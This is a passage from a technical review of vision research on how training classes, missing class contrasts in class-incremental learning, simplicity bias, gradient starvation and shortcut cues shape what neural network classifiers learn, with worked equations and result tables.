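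These experiments show more directly than the wildlife study that the classes in pretraining affect the representation, because the later layers could not adapt. But removing a class removes its images as well as its contrasts. If including frog classes in pretraining helps the network classify frogs later, the reason may be that it has seen many frogs rather than that it had to distinguish them from toads.

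The method also requires a lot of computation. At half an hour per network, the 7,540 networks would take a single graphics processor about five months. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) calls it "prohibitively slow" for choosing pretraining data, because the selection takes far more computation than the transfer itself.

### New classes that resemble training classes

In few-shot learning, a classifier has only a few labelled examples, which can do little to correct a poor representation, so gaps in the representation show up more clearly. Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, took networks trained on 64 ImageNet classes, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to five new classes with five labelled images each. Across 10,000 such tasks, the accuracy of one network ranged from 55.6% to 98%. Changing the classes affected accuracy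 about twice as much as changing the labelled images.

To find out why, the researchers linked each image to others with similar representations and used a program to find tightly linked communities of images. Two classes overlapped in the representation if their images often appeared in the same communities. The total overlap among five new classes had a correlation of 0.84 with the error on the task.

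Much of this overlap seemed to depend on the training classes. Golden retrievers and malamutes, two new dog breeds, had representations similar to those of salukis, a breed in the training set, and also overlapped with each other. Electric guitars, another new class, overlapped with five training classes, including stages, oboes and clogs. New classes with a single close match among the training classes overlapped less with other new classes. For bookshops, for example, that match was tobacco shops.

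Bontonou and colleagues conclude that the overlap between new classes depends more on the training classes than on the network. The overlaps were similar in two differently trained networks, with a correlation of 0.93. But both networks were trained on the same 64 classes, so the similarity could also arise because almost any network would represent golden retrievers and malamutes similarly. Distinguishing these explanations would require training on a different selection of classes.

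Li, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confusable Learning for Large-class Few-Shot Classification*, changed the contrasts in training without removing any classes. Few-shot networks often learn from many small tasks, each with its own set of classes, ordinarily selected at random. Li and colleagues picked a target class at random, then chose the other classes according to how often the current network confused them with it. As the network learned to separate some of these classes from the target, the procedure moved on to others. Like the cross-entropy gradient, this procedure emphasizes confusable classes, but it also decides which classes enter the task.

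They tested the representation on classes that were absent from training. On a collection of handwritten characters with 2,636 new classes, the change raised the accuracy of prototypical networks from 69.9% to 73.2%. On small versions of the ImageNet images, they trained on 522 classes of living things and tested on 410 classes of artefacts. The best method's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.5%, compared with about 0.2% for guessing. All four methods they tried improved on all three image collections.

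These experiments trained all the layers, and the same classes were available for training in both conditions. They are therefore better evidence than image-removal experiments that confusable classes improve a representation. However, the gains were mostly small, and the new procedure also changed the tasks so that each task tested the network only on images of the target class.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

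None of these experiments shows whether adding wolves to the training set gives the network a better representation of dogs. The closest evidence comes from the retrained networks in class unlearning research, but the researchers compared only the labels those networks gave.

A direct test would be to train three versions of the same network from scratch, all with the same photographs of dogs and cars. The first would also get photographs of wolves as a third class, and the second would get the same number of photographs of teapots instead. The third would get the wolf photographs labelled "dog", so it would train on the same images as the first without having to separate dogs from wolves. All the animals would have to appear in the same kinds of scene, or the first network could recognise wolves by snow in the background.

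The researchers could then freeze the three representations and fit linear classifiers to separate dogs from foxes, which none of the networks had seen. They would need to test with few and many labelled examples and compare the results with an untrained network. If the first network did better than the second but no better than the third, the wolf images alone could explain the improvement. If it also did better than the third, the contrast itself would have improved the representation.

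The researchers could edit photographs so that only the muzzle changes, to test whether the first network also relies on the muzzle more when it labels dogs. They could then fine-tune all three networks on foxes to see how much of any difference remains. One group of animals could be unusual, so they would have to repeat the comparison with many sets of classes and several random starting points for each.

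## Classes that are never trained side by side

Removing a class from the training set usually removes its photographs too, but training on classes in separate stages can remove a contrast while still using every photograph. Suppose the engineer trains a network on cats and dogs, deletes those photographs, and then continues training the same network on rabbits and ducks. The network has been trained on all four classes, but never on cats and rabbits in the same stage. In the final test, it has to choose among all four.

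In class-incremental learning, a classifier is trained in stages called tasks. Each task has its own classes, and the classifier normally trains only on the current task's examples. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists practical reasons for this: a device may have too little memory to keep old data, privacy rules may forbid keeping it, or retraining from scratch may take too much computation.

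Training a classifier on classes split into separate tasks is a natural experiment on missing contrasts. If one task is cat versus dog and another is rabbit versus duck, only two of the six possible pairs of animals share a task. Splitting the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten leaves 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs without a shared task.

### Forgetting and task confusion

A network trained first on cats and dogs, then on rabbits and ducks, may mislabel a cat as a dog because the later training changed the weights that separated them. This is called forgetting. The network may also mislabel a cat as a rabbit because it never learned to separate the two, which is called task confusion. *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori and Kim, 2024) objects to calling both errors "forgetting", since the second involves a distinction the network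 never learned.

One way to separate them is to label each test image with its task, so that the network only has to choose between cat and dog. Masana and colleagues compared accuracy with and without these labels after training on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Besides ordinary training, they tested two methods for reducing forgetting. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF penalises changes to the network's outputs for earlier classes.

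| Method | Task given | Task not given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.3% | 10.1% |
| EWC | 56.7% | 13.1% |
| LwF | 76.6% | 30.2% |

Both methods preserved much of what the network had learned within each task, but its accuracy was still low when it had to choose among all the classes. The difference between the columns overstates task confusion, because choosing among ten classes is easier for any network than choosing among 100.

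It also includes a bias towards recent classes. If the softmax covers all four animals during the second task, "cat" is always a wrong answer. Every rabbit photograph pushes the cat logit down, and there are no cat photographs to push it back up. The network can lower the loss by giving "cat" a low score on everything, without learning how cats and rabbits differ. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) shows an extreme case with handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. A network trained with a version of EWC got almost no images of the first eight digits right and tended to label them as one of the last two.

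Leaving the earlier classes out of the softmax removes this downward pressure. In the survey, this change raised accuracy with ordinary training from 7.9% to the 10.1% in the table. But it also removes the only terms that compared rabbit photographs with the cat weights.

Freezing old features doesn't solve the problem either. *Resolving Task Confusion in Dynamic Expansion Architectures for Class Incremental Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that add a new sub-network for every task and freeze the existing ones. When the researchers rescaled the logits of the new classes and changed how the network combined its features, the network misclassified far fewer examples of old classes as new ones. But other confusions between tasks increased, so correcting the bias toward new classes partly replaced one kind of error with another.

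### A representation trained without the contrasts

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, removed the contrasts between tasks from the training of the representation and left the images alone. They stored some images of every class and mixed them into later training. One version of the network used the ordinary loss over all the classes seen so far. For a cat photograph, this is

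$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}} + e^{z_{\text{rabbit}} - z_{\text{cat}}} + e^{z_{\text{duck}} - z_{\text{cat}}}\bigr).$$

The other version compared each image only with classes from its own task, which reduces the loss for a cat image to $\log(1 + e^{z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}})$. After each task, the researchers froze the representation and refitted the last layer on an equal number of stored images from each class. Both versions used the ordinary loss for this step, so both last layers learned to separate cats from rabbits, but the representation trained only within tasks had not.

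| CIFAR-100 split into | Images kept per class | Contrasts between tasks | Only within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| 10 tasks | 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| 10 tasks | All | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| 20 tasks | 20 | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| 20 tasks | All | 67.0% | 51.8% |

The rows with every image kept are the most informative, because a shortage of old images can't explain the result. Removing the contrasts lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points with ten tasks and 15 with twenty. This is much better evidence that contrasts improve a representation than the experiments that removed whole classes. But a representation trained on only 450 of the 4,950 class pairs supported 56.6% accuracy, so it must have held many distinctions it was never trained to make.

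With only five stored images per class, the extra contrasts made no clear difference. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also note that these contrasts don't explain most of the shortfall at 20 images per class. When the representation was trained without contrasts between tasks, storing every image instead of 20 per class raised accuracy from 34.8% to 56.6%. The researchers think the extra images mainly improve the features within each task. But those images also give the last layer 25 times as many examples for learning the boundaries between tasks, so part of the gain may still come from better contrasts.

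The same paper measured how much of the decline was forgetting. With ten tasks and 20 stored images per class, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 28.8 points from its best level. This usual measure of forgetting doesn't account for the growing list of possible answers. The researchers also tested each later network on the classes seen up to an earlier stage, with only those classes allowed as answers, and the average fall was 0.4 points. Most of the apparent forgetting came from the growing list of classes, although an average can hide losses offset by gains elsewhere.

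### Taking turns to prevent forgetting

In *CroMo-Mixup*, Mushtaq, Yaldiz and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of training classes apart from the effect of forgetting. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and switched tasks after every training step, returning to each task throughout training. The network therefore had no time to forget a task, but each batch (the images used in one step) came from a single task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on batches drawn from all 100 classes.

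The researchers used four self-supervised methods and ordinary training with labels. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to each representation and measured its accuracy on the training images. When they put the classes in separate tasks, accuracy fell by at least 4 percentage points for all four self-supervised methods. The classifier distinguished classes within a task about as well as before, but it more often chose a class from the wrong task. Accuracy did not fall when every task had some images of all 100 classes, so the loss came from separating the classes rather than from dividing the images into tasks.

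Training with labels showed no loss in either test. This need not contradict Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, because classes can be contrasted without sharing a batch. If the softmax covers all the classes, a rabbit photograph is compared with the cat weights even when the batch contains no cats. Because the tasks take turns, a cat photograph is soon compared with the rabbit weights in a later step.

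SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods, has no such class weights. It pushes each image away only from others in the same batch, so it never contrasts cats with rabbits if the two are never in the same batch. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because BYOL, another of the methods, also lost accuracy and doesn't push images apart at all.

### The loss matrix

Khademi Nori and Kim tried to prove that task confusion is unavoidable for discriminative classifiers. They start by rewriting the loss as a sum over pairs of classes. Let $L_k$ be the part of the average loss that comes from examples of class $k$. With $N$ classes, each class belongs to $N - 1$ pairs, so

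$$L = \sum_k L_k = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k<l}(L_k + L_l).$$

The version of the loss in the paper's main text has a counting error. It includes each pair twice, as cat–dog and as dog–cat, but uses the factor $1/(N-1)$ when it should use $1/(2(N-1))$. The version in the appendix includes each pair once and is correct. The error doubles the loss without moving its minimum, so it doesn't affect the later argument.

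They then arrange the pairs in a matrix. With two tasks, it looks like this:

| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | – | Trained | Not trained | Not trained |
| **Dog** | Trained | – | Not trained | Not trained |
| **Rabbit** | Not trained | Not trained | – | Trained |
| **Duck** | Not trained | Not trained | Trained | – |

Training on one task at a time lowers the diagonal blocks one after another. Forgetting is a rise in an earlier block while the network learns a later task. Task confusion is the failure of training to ever lower the off-diagonal blocks.

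Their infeasibility theorem concerns a network that has avoided forgetting completely, so that the sum of its diagonal blocks is as low as possible. Such a network does not minimise the total loss if the diagonal loss and the total loss are "incompatible", meaning that they have their minima at different weights and each has a nonzero slope at the other's minimum.

The feasibility theorem covers generative classifiers, which model each class separately. Their loss has one term per class and no terms for pairs of classes. If training prevents forgetting and brings every class's term to its minimum, the total loss is also at its minimum.

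### What the theorems leave open

The pairwise formula groups the training examples by pairs of classes, but it doesn't isolate the contrast within each pair, because each $L_k$ still uses a softmax over all $N$ classes. For example, the cat–rabbit term, $L_{\text{cat}} + L_{\text{rabbit}}$, would be large if the network labelled every cat "dog", even if it never confused a cat with a rabbit.

This undermines the infeasibility theorem. In the example, the diagonal blocks add up to

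$$\frac{L_{\text{cat}} + L_{\text{dog}}}{3} + \frac{L_{\text{rabbit}} + L_{\text{duck}}}{3} = \frac{L}{3}.$$

A network that minimises the diagonal then also minimises the total, so the two losses must be compatible. This is also true whenever all the tasks have the same number of classes.

The argument works better if each diagonal block uses only the logits of its own task, as in the within-task loss of Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues. Adding 100 to both the cat and dog logits would then leave the diagonal loss unchanged, but the network would classify almost every rabbit as a cat or a dog. Training within tasks therefore can't determine how the cat logit should compare with the rabbit logit.

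Even then, the two losses can be compatible. A flexible network that outputs the true probabilities for all four animals also gives the true odds of cat against dog, so the same weights can minimise both losses. Khademi Nori and Kim defend their assumption by noting that learning a new task disturbs old ones in practice. That is evidence that tasks conflict with each other, but it doesn't show that the within-task loss conflicts with the loss over all classes. The mathematics implies only that training within tasks leaves the boundaries between tasks undetermined, not that good boundaries are impossible.

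Experiments support the weaker claim. Khademi Nori and Kim suggest that a method that only prevents forgetting can't exceed an accuracy of $100/T$ percent with $T$ tasks. A network would score this if it classified perfectly within each task but guessed the task at random. In their tests, such methods stayed below the limit. But in the survey by Masana and colleagues, where the limit would be 10%, EWC reached 13.1% and LwF 30.2%. Khademi Nori and Kim acknowledge that some published results exceed their limit, but they don't explain why.

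The feasibility theorem does not guarantee accurate classification, because a model with the minimal loss for its class is only as good as its design allows. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, a generative classifier with a separate model for each class reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for ordinary training and 82.1% for a discriminative network trained on all ten classes together.

### Replay

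The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier classes into later training. A stored cat photograph adds the missing term $e^{z_{\text{rabbit}} - z_{\text{cat}}}$ to the loss, so lowering the cat logit on every image now raises the loss on that photograph. In the survey by Masana and colleagues, 2,000 stored images raised the accuracy of ordinary training after ten CIFAR-100 tasks from 10.1% to 37.9%. LwF with the same stored images reached only 30.8%.

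Replay restores the contrast unevenly. With 20 stored cat images and 500 new rabbit images, rabbits are 25 times as common in the training data. By Bayes' rule, this raises the ideal rabbit logit by $\log 25$, about 3.2, relative to the cat logit. Refitting the last layer on equal numbers of stored images from each class removes this bias, but 20 photographs still show only a few of the ways in which cats differ from rabbits.

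Some methods try to get more contrasts from the same stored images. Mushtaq and colleagues blended pairs of images and trained a self-supervised network to recognise how similar each blend was to its two sources. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, accuracy was 54.2% when both images came from the same task and 62.3% when they came from different tasks. The contrast between tasks probably explains much of the gain, although blending across tasks also brings in old images, which may reduce forgetting on its own.

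If privacy rules forbid storing images, a second network can generate substitutes. Khademi Nori and Kim show that this can match training on all the data together only if the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. In their tests, one such method reached 91.1% accuracy on handwritten digits but 18.1% on CIFAR-10, where it did no better than ordinary training.

### Starting from a pretrained network

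Many recent systems learn only a small part of their representation incrementally. *From Isolation to Integration* (2026) describes a shift towards freezing a large pretrained network and adding only a small set of new weights for each task.

Pretraining can separate classes before the first task begins. *Miles* (2026) compared each image's distance from the average representation of its own class with its distances from the averages of other classes. On six datasets, images in the pretrained networks were much closer to their own class average than to the others. In a network with random weights, the two kinds of distance overlapped too much to identify an image's class reliably.

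Starting from a pretrained network makes incremental learning easier, but it also makes the experiment a poorer test of missing contrasts. The network may have learned to tell cats from rabbits long before the engineer put them in separate tasks. Masana and colleagues left pretrained networks out of their comparison partly for this reason. *Representation Calibration and Uncertainty Guidance for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) reports that CLIP correctly labelled 89.99% of the images in a 100-class test without training on the tasks, and attributes this to overlap between the test and CLIP's pretraining data. The incremental methods in that test differed little from one another because they had little left to learn.

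Pretraining doesn't remove the problem entirely. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantum-Gated Task-interaction Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* that features for different tasks can still become entangled, which causes errors when the system misjudges which task an input belongs to.

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) studies networks that output class names as text, and finds that near-duplicate classes account for most of the loss. For example, after learning "city of death", a network may give that answer for examples of the earlier class "city of residence".

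## Which cue a network uses when several would do

Even if a network trains on all its classes together, the training data can contain several cues that tell them apart. If every dog in the engineer's collection is indoors and every wolf is on snow, a network could use the muzzle, the snow or both. Researchers mostly use artificial data to study which cues a network relies on, because they can then control how well each cue predicts the label and how hard it is to learn.

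### The simpler cue

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the cue allows. If one class always has low values and the other high values, the boundary needs one piece, a single cut-off. If the classes alternate in five blocks along a line, it needs four.

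Researchers built datasets in which one simple cue and many complex ones all predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled the values of a cue among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex cues at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The same kind of network learned the complex cues perfectly when the simple one was missing, so they were not too hard to learn.

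In one experiment, researchers joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. Every image in one class had a 0 above an automobile, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck. Four network designs relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs left their logits essentially unchanged. One of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

A network can rely on a simple cue even when a more complex one would give better accuracy. In another dataset, a network could reach only 95% accuracy with the simple cue, but 100% with any one of the complex cues. The networks still used only the simple cue, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorised many of the training examples for which the simple cue was wrong.

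Counting pieces works here because the researchers built the cues themselves, but nobody can say how many pieces a natural cue such as a muzzle needs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial images because there is no general definition of a feature.

The untrained network provides another measure of how easy a cue is. Hermann and Lampinen varied colour, shape and texture in simple images. According to the summary by Shah and colleagues, training increased reliance on relevant features that a probe could partly recover before training. It suppressed features that did not separate the classes or were correlated with others. The network's design can therefore give a cue an advantage before it is trained on any labels.

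Shuffling shows which cue a network uses, but the network's representation may also contain the unused one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the joined images again and found that the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of trained networks respond to the photograph. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), which used all ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, instead found some evidence that training can erase features present in the random starting weights. The Dominoes experiments described earlier also had mixed results, so whether the representation keeps the unused cue seems to depend on the images and the network.

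### How one cue starves another

A network may fail to learn the muzzle because the snow has already lowered the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed this effect for two classes. Let $y$ be 1 for a wolf and −1 for a dog, and let $f(x)$ be the wolf logit minus the dog logit. They used the loss

$$L = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta \rVert^2,$$

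where $\theta$ contains all the weights and the last term penalises large ones. As before, an example's pull on every weight shrinks with the probability given to the wrong class, here $1/(1 + e^{y f(x)})$. Once the snow has made this small, the muzzle weights get almost no gradient either.

A linear classifier shows how strong the effect can be. Give every wolf a muzzle score of 1 and a snow score of $s$, and every dog a muzzle score of −1 and a snow score of $-s$. If we average the loss over the examples, training ends where

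$$w_{\text{muzzle}} = \frac{1}{\lambda(1 + e^{g})}, \qquad w_{\text{snow}} = s\,w_{\text{muzzle}}, \qquad g = (1 + s^2)\,w_{\text{muzzle}}.$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the correct logit and the other one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the solutions are as follows.

| Strength of snow, $s$ | Part of the gap from the muzzle | Part of the gap from snow | p(correct), usual scene | p(correct), scenes swapped |
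|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.36 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 3.73 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 4.72 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The muzzle is equally informative in every row, but its weight in the last row is less than a sixth of its weight in the first. The classifier in the last row looks slightly better on ordinary photographs but gets almost every dog on snow wrong.

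Pezeshki and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks whose output changes almost linearly with their weights. If training couples two features of unequal strength, increasing the strength of the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. A "feature" in the proof is a mathematical direction in which the examples vary, so it may not correspond to anything recognisable, such as snow.

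They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When a narrow gap made it possible to separate the classes by horizontal position alone, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of reducing overfitting did not change this. After a slight shift closed the gap, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position.

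A frequent feature can also slow the learning of a rarer one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. Hong and colleagues' theory describes much the same process, in which the ears that all dogs share slow the learning of a poodle's coat.

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalising large logits instead of large weights. They tested this on coloured digits labelled by whether the digit was below 5. Colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The network still learned colour with the penalty. On images with colour but no digit, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, but the one trained with it was less confident, so a digit's shape could outweigh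 its colour.

In this test, colour predicted the training labels more often than shape did, because the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong and shape predicted only 75% of them. They also tuned the penalty using the test conditions, as they acknowledge. The penalty would not help the linear classifier in the table if training started from zero weights. The classifier's muzzle and snow scores always rise and fall together, so the two weights would keep the ratio 1 to $s$.

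### Why a sufficient core feature can still lose

Suppose the collection includes a few dogs on snow and a few wolves indoors. Now only the muzzle predicts every label, so a network could ignore the scene. Two papers explain why it may still use the scene, based on the maximum-margin boundary that gradient descent approaches on separable data.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that the weight a maximum-margin classifier gives a spurious feature depends on how large the weights on the other features must be for two tasks. The first task is to classify every training example by the required margin, and the second is to do so only for the exceptions to the spurious pattern, while keeping the remaining examples from falling on the wrong side. The second task never needs larger weights than the first.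 If it needs much smaller ones, the classifier must give the spurious feature substantial weight, but if both tasks need weights of about the same size, the spurious feature's weight must be small.

Fitting only the exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting the whole set, even though the muzzle works for every photograph, because photographs also contain details that a classifier can memorise. For example, 1,000 photographs might have muzzle scores of ±1, snow scores of ±3, and one detail each, of size 10, that appears in no other photograph. If ten of them are exceptions, the weights for the exceptions are 0.32 times as large as those for the whole set. The maximum-margin classifier then gets about 0.33 of the required gap of 1 from the muzzle and 0.65 from the snow. It fits the ten exceptions by memorising their details, and it labels a new dog on snow "wolf".

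With 100 exceptions the ratio is 0.74. The muzzle contributes 0.79 and the snow only 0.17, so the classifier gets the new dog right. Memorising 100 photographs takes more total weight than memorising ten, so the muzzle becomes the solution that needs less weight.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on data with one feature that always predicted the label and a shortcut that usually did. The model used the shortcut wherever it worked and overfitted the examples where it failed. The final training loss was around one billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a poor solution. They proved that the preference for a large margin causes this dependence on the shortcut.

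The margin account seems to conflict with a proof by Shah and colleagues that a network with one hidden layer can rely on a simple cue even when the classes lie much closer together along that cue than along a complex one. A boundary that used both cues would have a larger margin. But the proof covers a short period of training, while the maximum margin is a limit that training approaches slowly. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that a boundary can have a large margin in the network's internal representation and a small one in the input. To predict the cue from the margin, we would have to know how strongly the representation expresses each cue, which depends on the network.

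### A proof that follows the whole of training

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network with both layers trained. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called XOR. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

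The proof divides training into three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, the signs of each unit's weights line up so that the unit's response to the spurious number pushes the output in the direction that usually matches the label.
- The spurious weights then grow exponentially until they determine almost every answer. The XOR weights also grow by a constant factor at each step, but they have a much smaller head start.
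- For most of training, the spurious weights grow more and more slowly because the network already classifies the typical examples confidently. That same confidence removes the gradient for XOR, so the XOR weights hardly grow.

As $d$ increases, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on the typical examples and 0% on the exceptions. The examples the network has seen would have been enough for it to learn XOR without the spurious number.

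The proof requires the fraction of exceptions, $\lambda$, to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so exceptions must become rarer as the inputs get longer. A formula from the proof suggests why. The spurious weights stop growing when the logit gap on typical examples reaches $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is also the gap that Bayes' rule gives for a cue that is right with probability $1-\lambda$. If 10% of the examples are exceptions, growth stops at a gap of 2.2, where the wrong class still gets a probability of 0.1, so some gradient remains for learning XOR. If 0.1% are exceptions, growth stops at 6.9, where that probability is only 0.001.

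In simulations with 100 inputs, XOR remained suppressed when 10% of the examples were exceptions. When the share of exceptions was large enough, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept responding to the spurious number, so the network held the two features in separate groups of units. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for this case covers only a simplified model of a single unit.

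Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly and that the digit became dominant only later. A test of which cue a network uses can therefore give a different result early in training than at the end.

### When the cue is reliable

If a network learns the shortcut first, it might help to make the shortcut unreliable at the start of training. Park, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) by blending one of ten textures into each CIFAR-10 photograph. The texture matched the photograph's class with probability $p$, so it carried no information about the class at $p = 0.10$. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on these images, then on images in which texture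 was a highly reliable cue. In the test images, the texture always belonged to the wrong class.

| Early match, $p$ | Named the object, before later training | Followed the texture, before | Named the object, after one pass | Followed the texture, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 1.00 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

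One pass through the later data removed most of the benefit, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture every time. The columns for the earlier test show only that reliability matters, because each network had trained with a single value of $p$ by then. Only effects that survive the later training are evidence about timing, and very little survived here. More survived in a similar experiment with handwritten digits. After one pass of later training, a small convolutional network named 63.3% of the conflicting digits if it had started with $p = 0.25$, and 12.5% if it had started with $p = 0.75$.

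Park and colleagues also froze seven representations of the CIFAR-10 images and fitted only a last layer. Accuracy on conflicting images fell from 56.9% at $p = 0.10$ to 11.4% at $p = 1$. The representations were the same in both conditions, so only the network's use of the cues changed.

Degrading the training images did not have the same effect as making the texture unreliable. With one frozen transformer, a last layer fitted at $p = 0.50$ scored 89.4% on images like those in training, and one fitted to degraded images with a perfectly reliable texture scored 89.1%. On conflicting images, the first scored 72.5% and the second 3.7%. All these textures were artificial overlays, and a natural cue such as fur may be harder to separate from the object.

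### Texture or shape

Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs favour texture, while people favour shape. They showed people and networks images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as an airplane with the texture of clocks, and recorded which object each named.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the design favoured this result. The clock texture also included colours and pieces of clock outlines, and it covered the background as well as the airplane. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

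Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time instead. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting images to grey. They tested networks and 20 people on 800 images from 16 categories. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

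| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

After basic training, the standard convolutional network ResNet-50 lost far more performance when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape.

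The sizes of the numbers in the two columns can't be fairly compared, though, because by the researchers' measures a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. The stronger evidence is that the network lost most of its accuracy even though shuffling left the texture inside the pieces intact, so texture alone was not enough for it.

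The two tests also measure different things, and one classifier can give opposite results on them. Consider the linear classifier with $s = 2$ from the earlier table. It labels a dog on snow "wolf", so a conflict test would show that it relies more on the background than on the muzzle. With a wolf on snow, the classifier is still correct if we remove the snow by setting its score to zero, which leaves a gap of 0.93 from the muzzle, and it is also correct if we remove the muzzle instead. A suppression test would therefore show no loss of accuracy from removing either cue.

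The Waterbirds networks similarly did badly on birds against the wrong background but well on birds against plain grey. Geirhos and colleagues could therefore be right that networks often follow texture when it conflicts with shape, while Burgert and colleagues are right that networks can manage with much less texture. But if the clock texture contained pieces of clock outlines, the networks may sometimes have used local shape when they seemed to follow texture.

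### What the training data leave open

When the muzzle and the snow agree in every photograph, the data determine only how large their combined effect should be. Without a penalty on the weights, the linear classifier would have the same loss whether it got the whole gap from the muzzle or from the snow. How it splits the gap between them depends on how strongly its representation expresses each cue, what weights it starts with, and how the optimiser changes those weights.

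Even when the data are fixed, the architecture and training procedure can greatly affect which cue a network uses. Park and colleagues trained two small networks on digits with perfectly matching textures. When digit and texture conflicted, the convolutional network correctly named 3.2% of the digits, and a network that used attention between image patches named 48.0%. Li, Gai and Zhang found that smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. In the table from Burgert and colleagues, changing only the training procedure of ResNet-50 more than doubled the accuracy it retained when local shape was disrupted.

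Adding exceptions gives the data more influence over which cue the network uses. With unlimited photographs, a flexible enough network would have to use the muzzle whenever the snow was misleading to reach the lowest loss. With a finite collection, a network can still rely on the snow and memorise the exceptions. No fixed number of exceptions always prevents this, because the number needed depends on how strong the snow cue is and how easily the network memorises.

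The kind of image also affects which cue a network uses. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on several kinds of image, using the same basic procedure. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, probably because fields and housing estates differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines.

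## Spurious features as missing combinations

How much a network relies on the snow depends on how many dogs on snow and wolves indoors it sees in training. We can find the combinations missing from a training set by counting its examples in a table with a row for each label and a column for each background. The Waterbirds dataset is a convenient example because researchers chose the counts.

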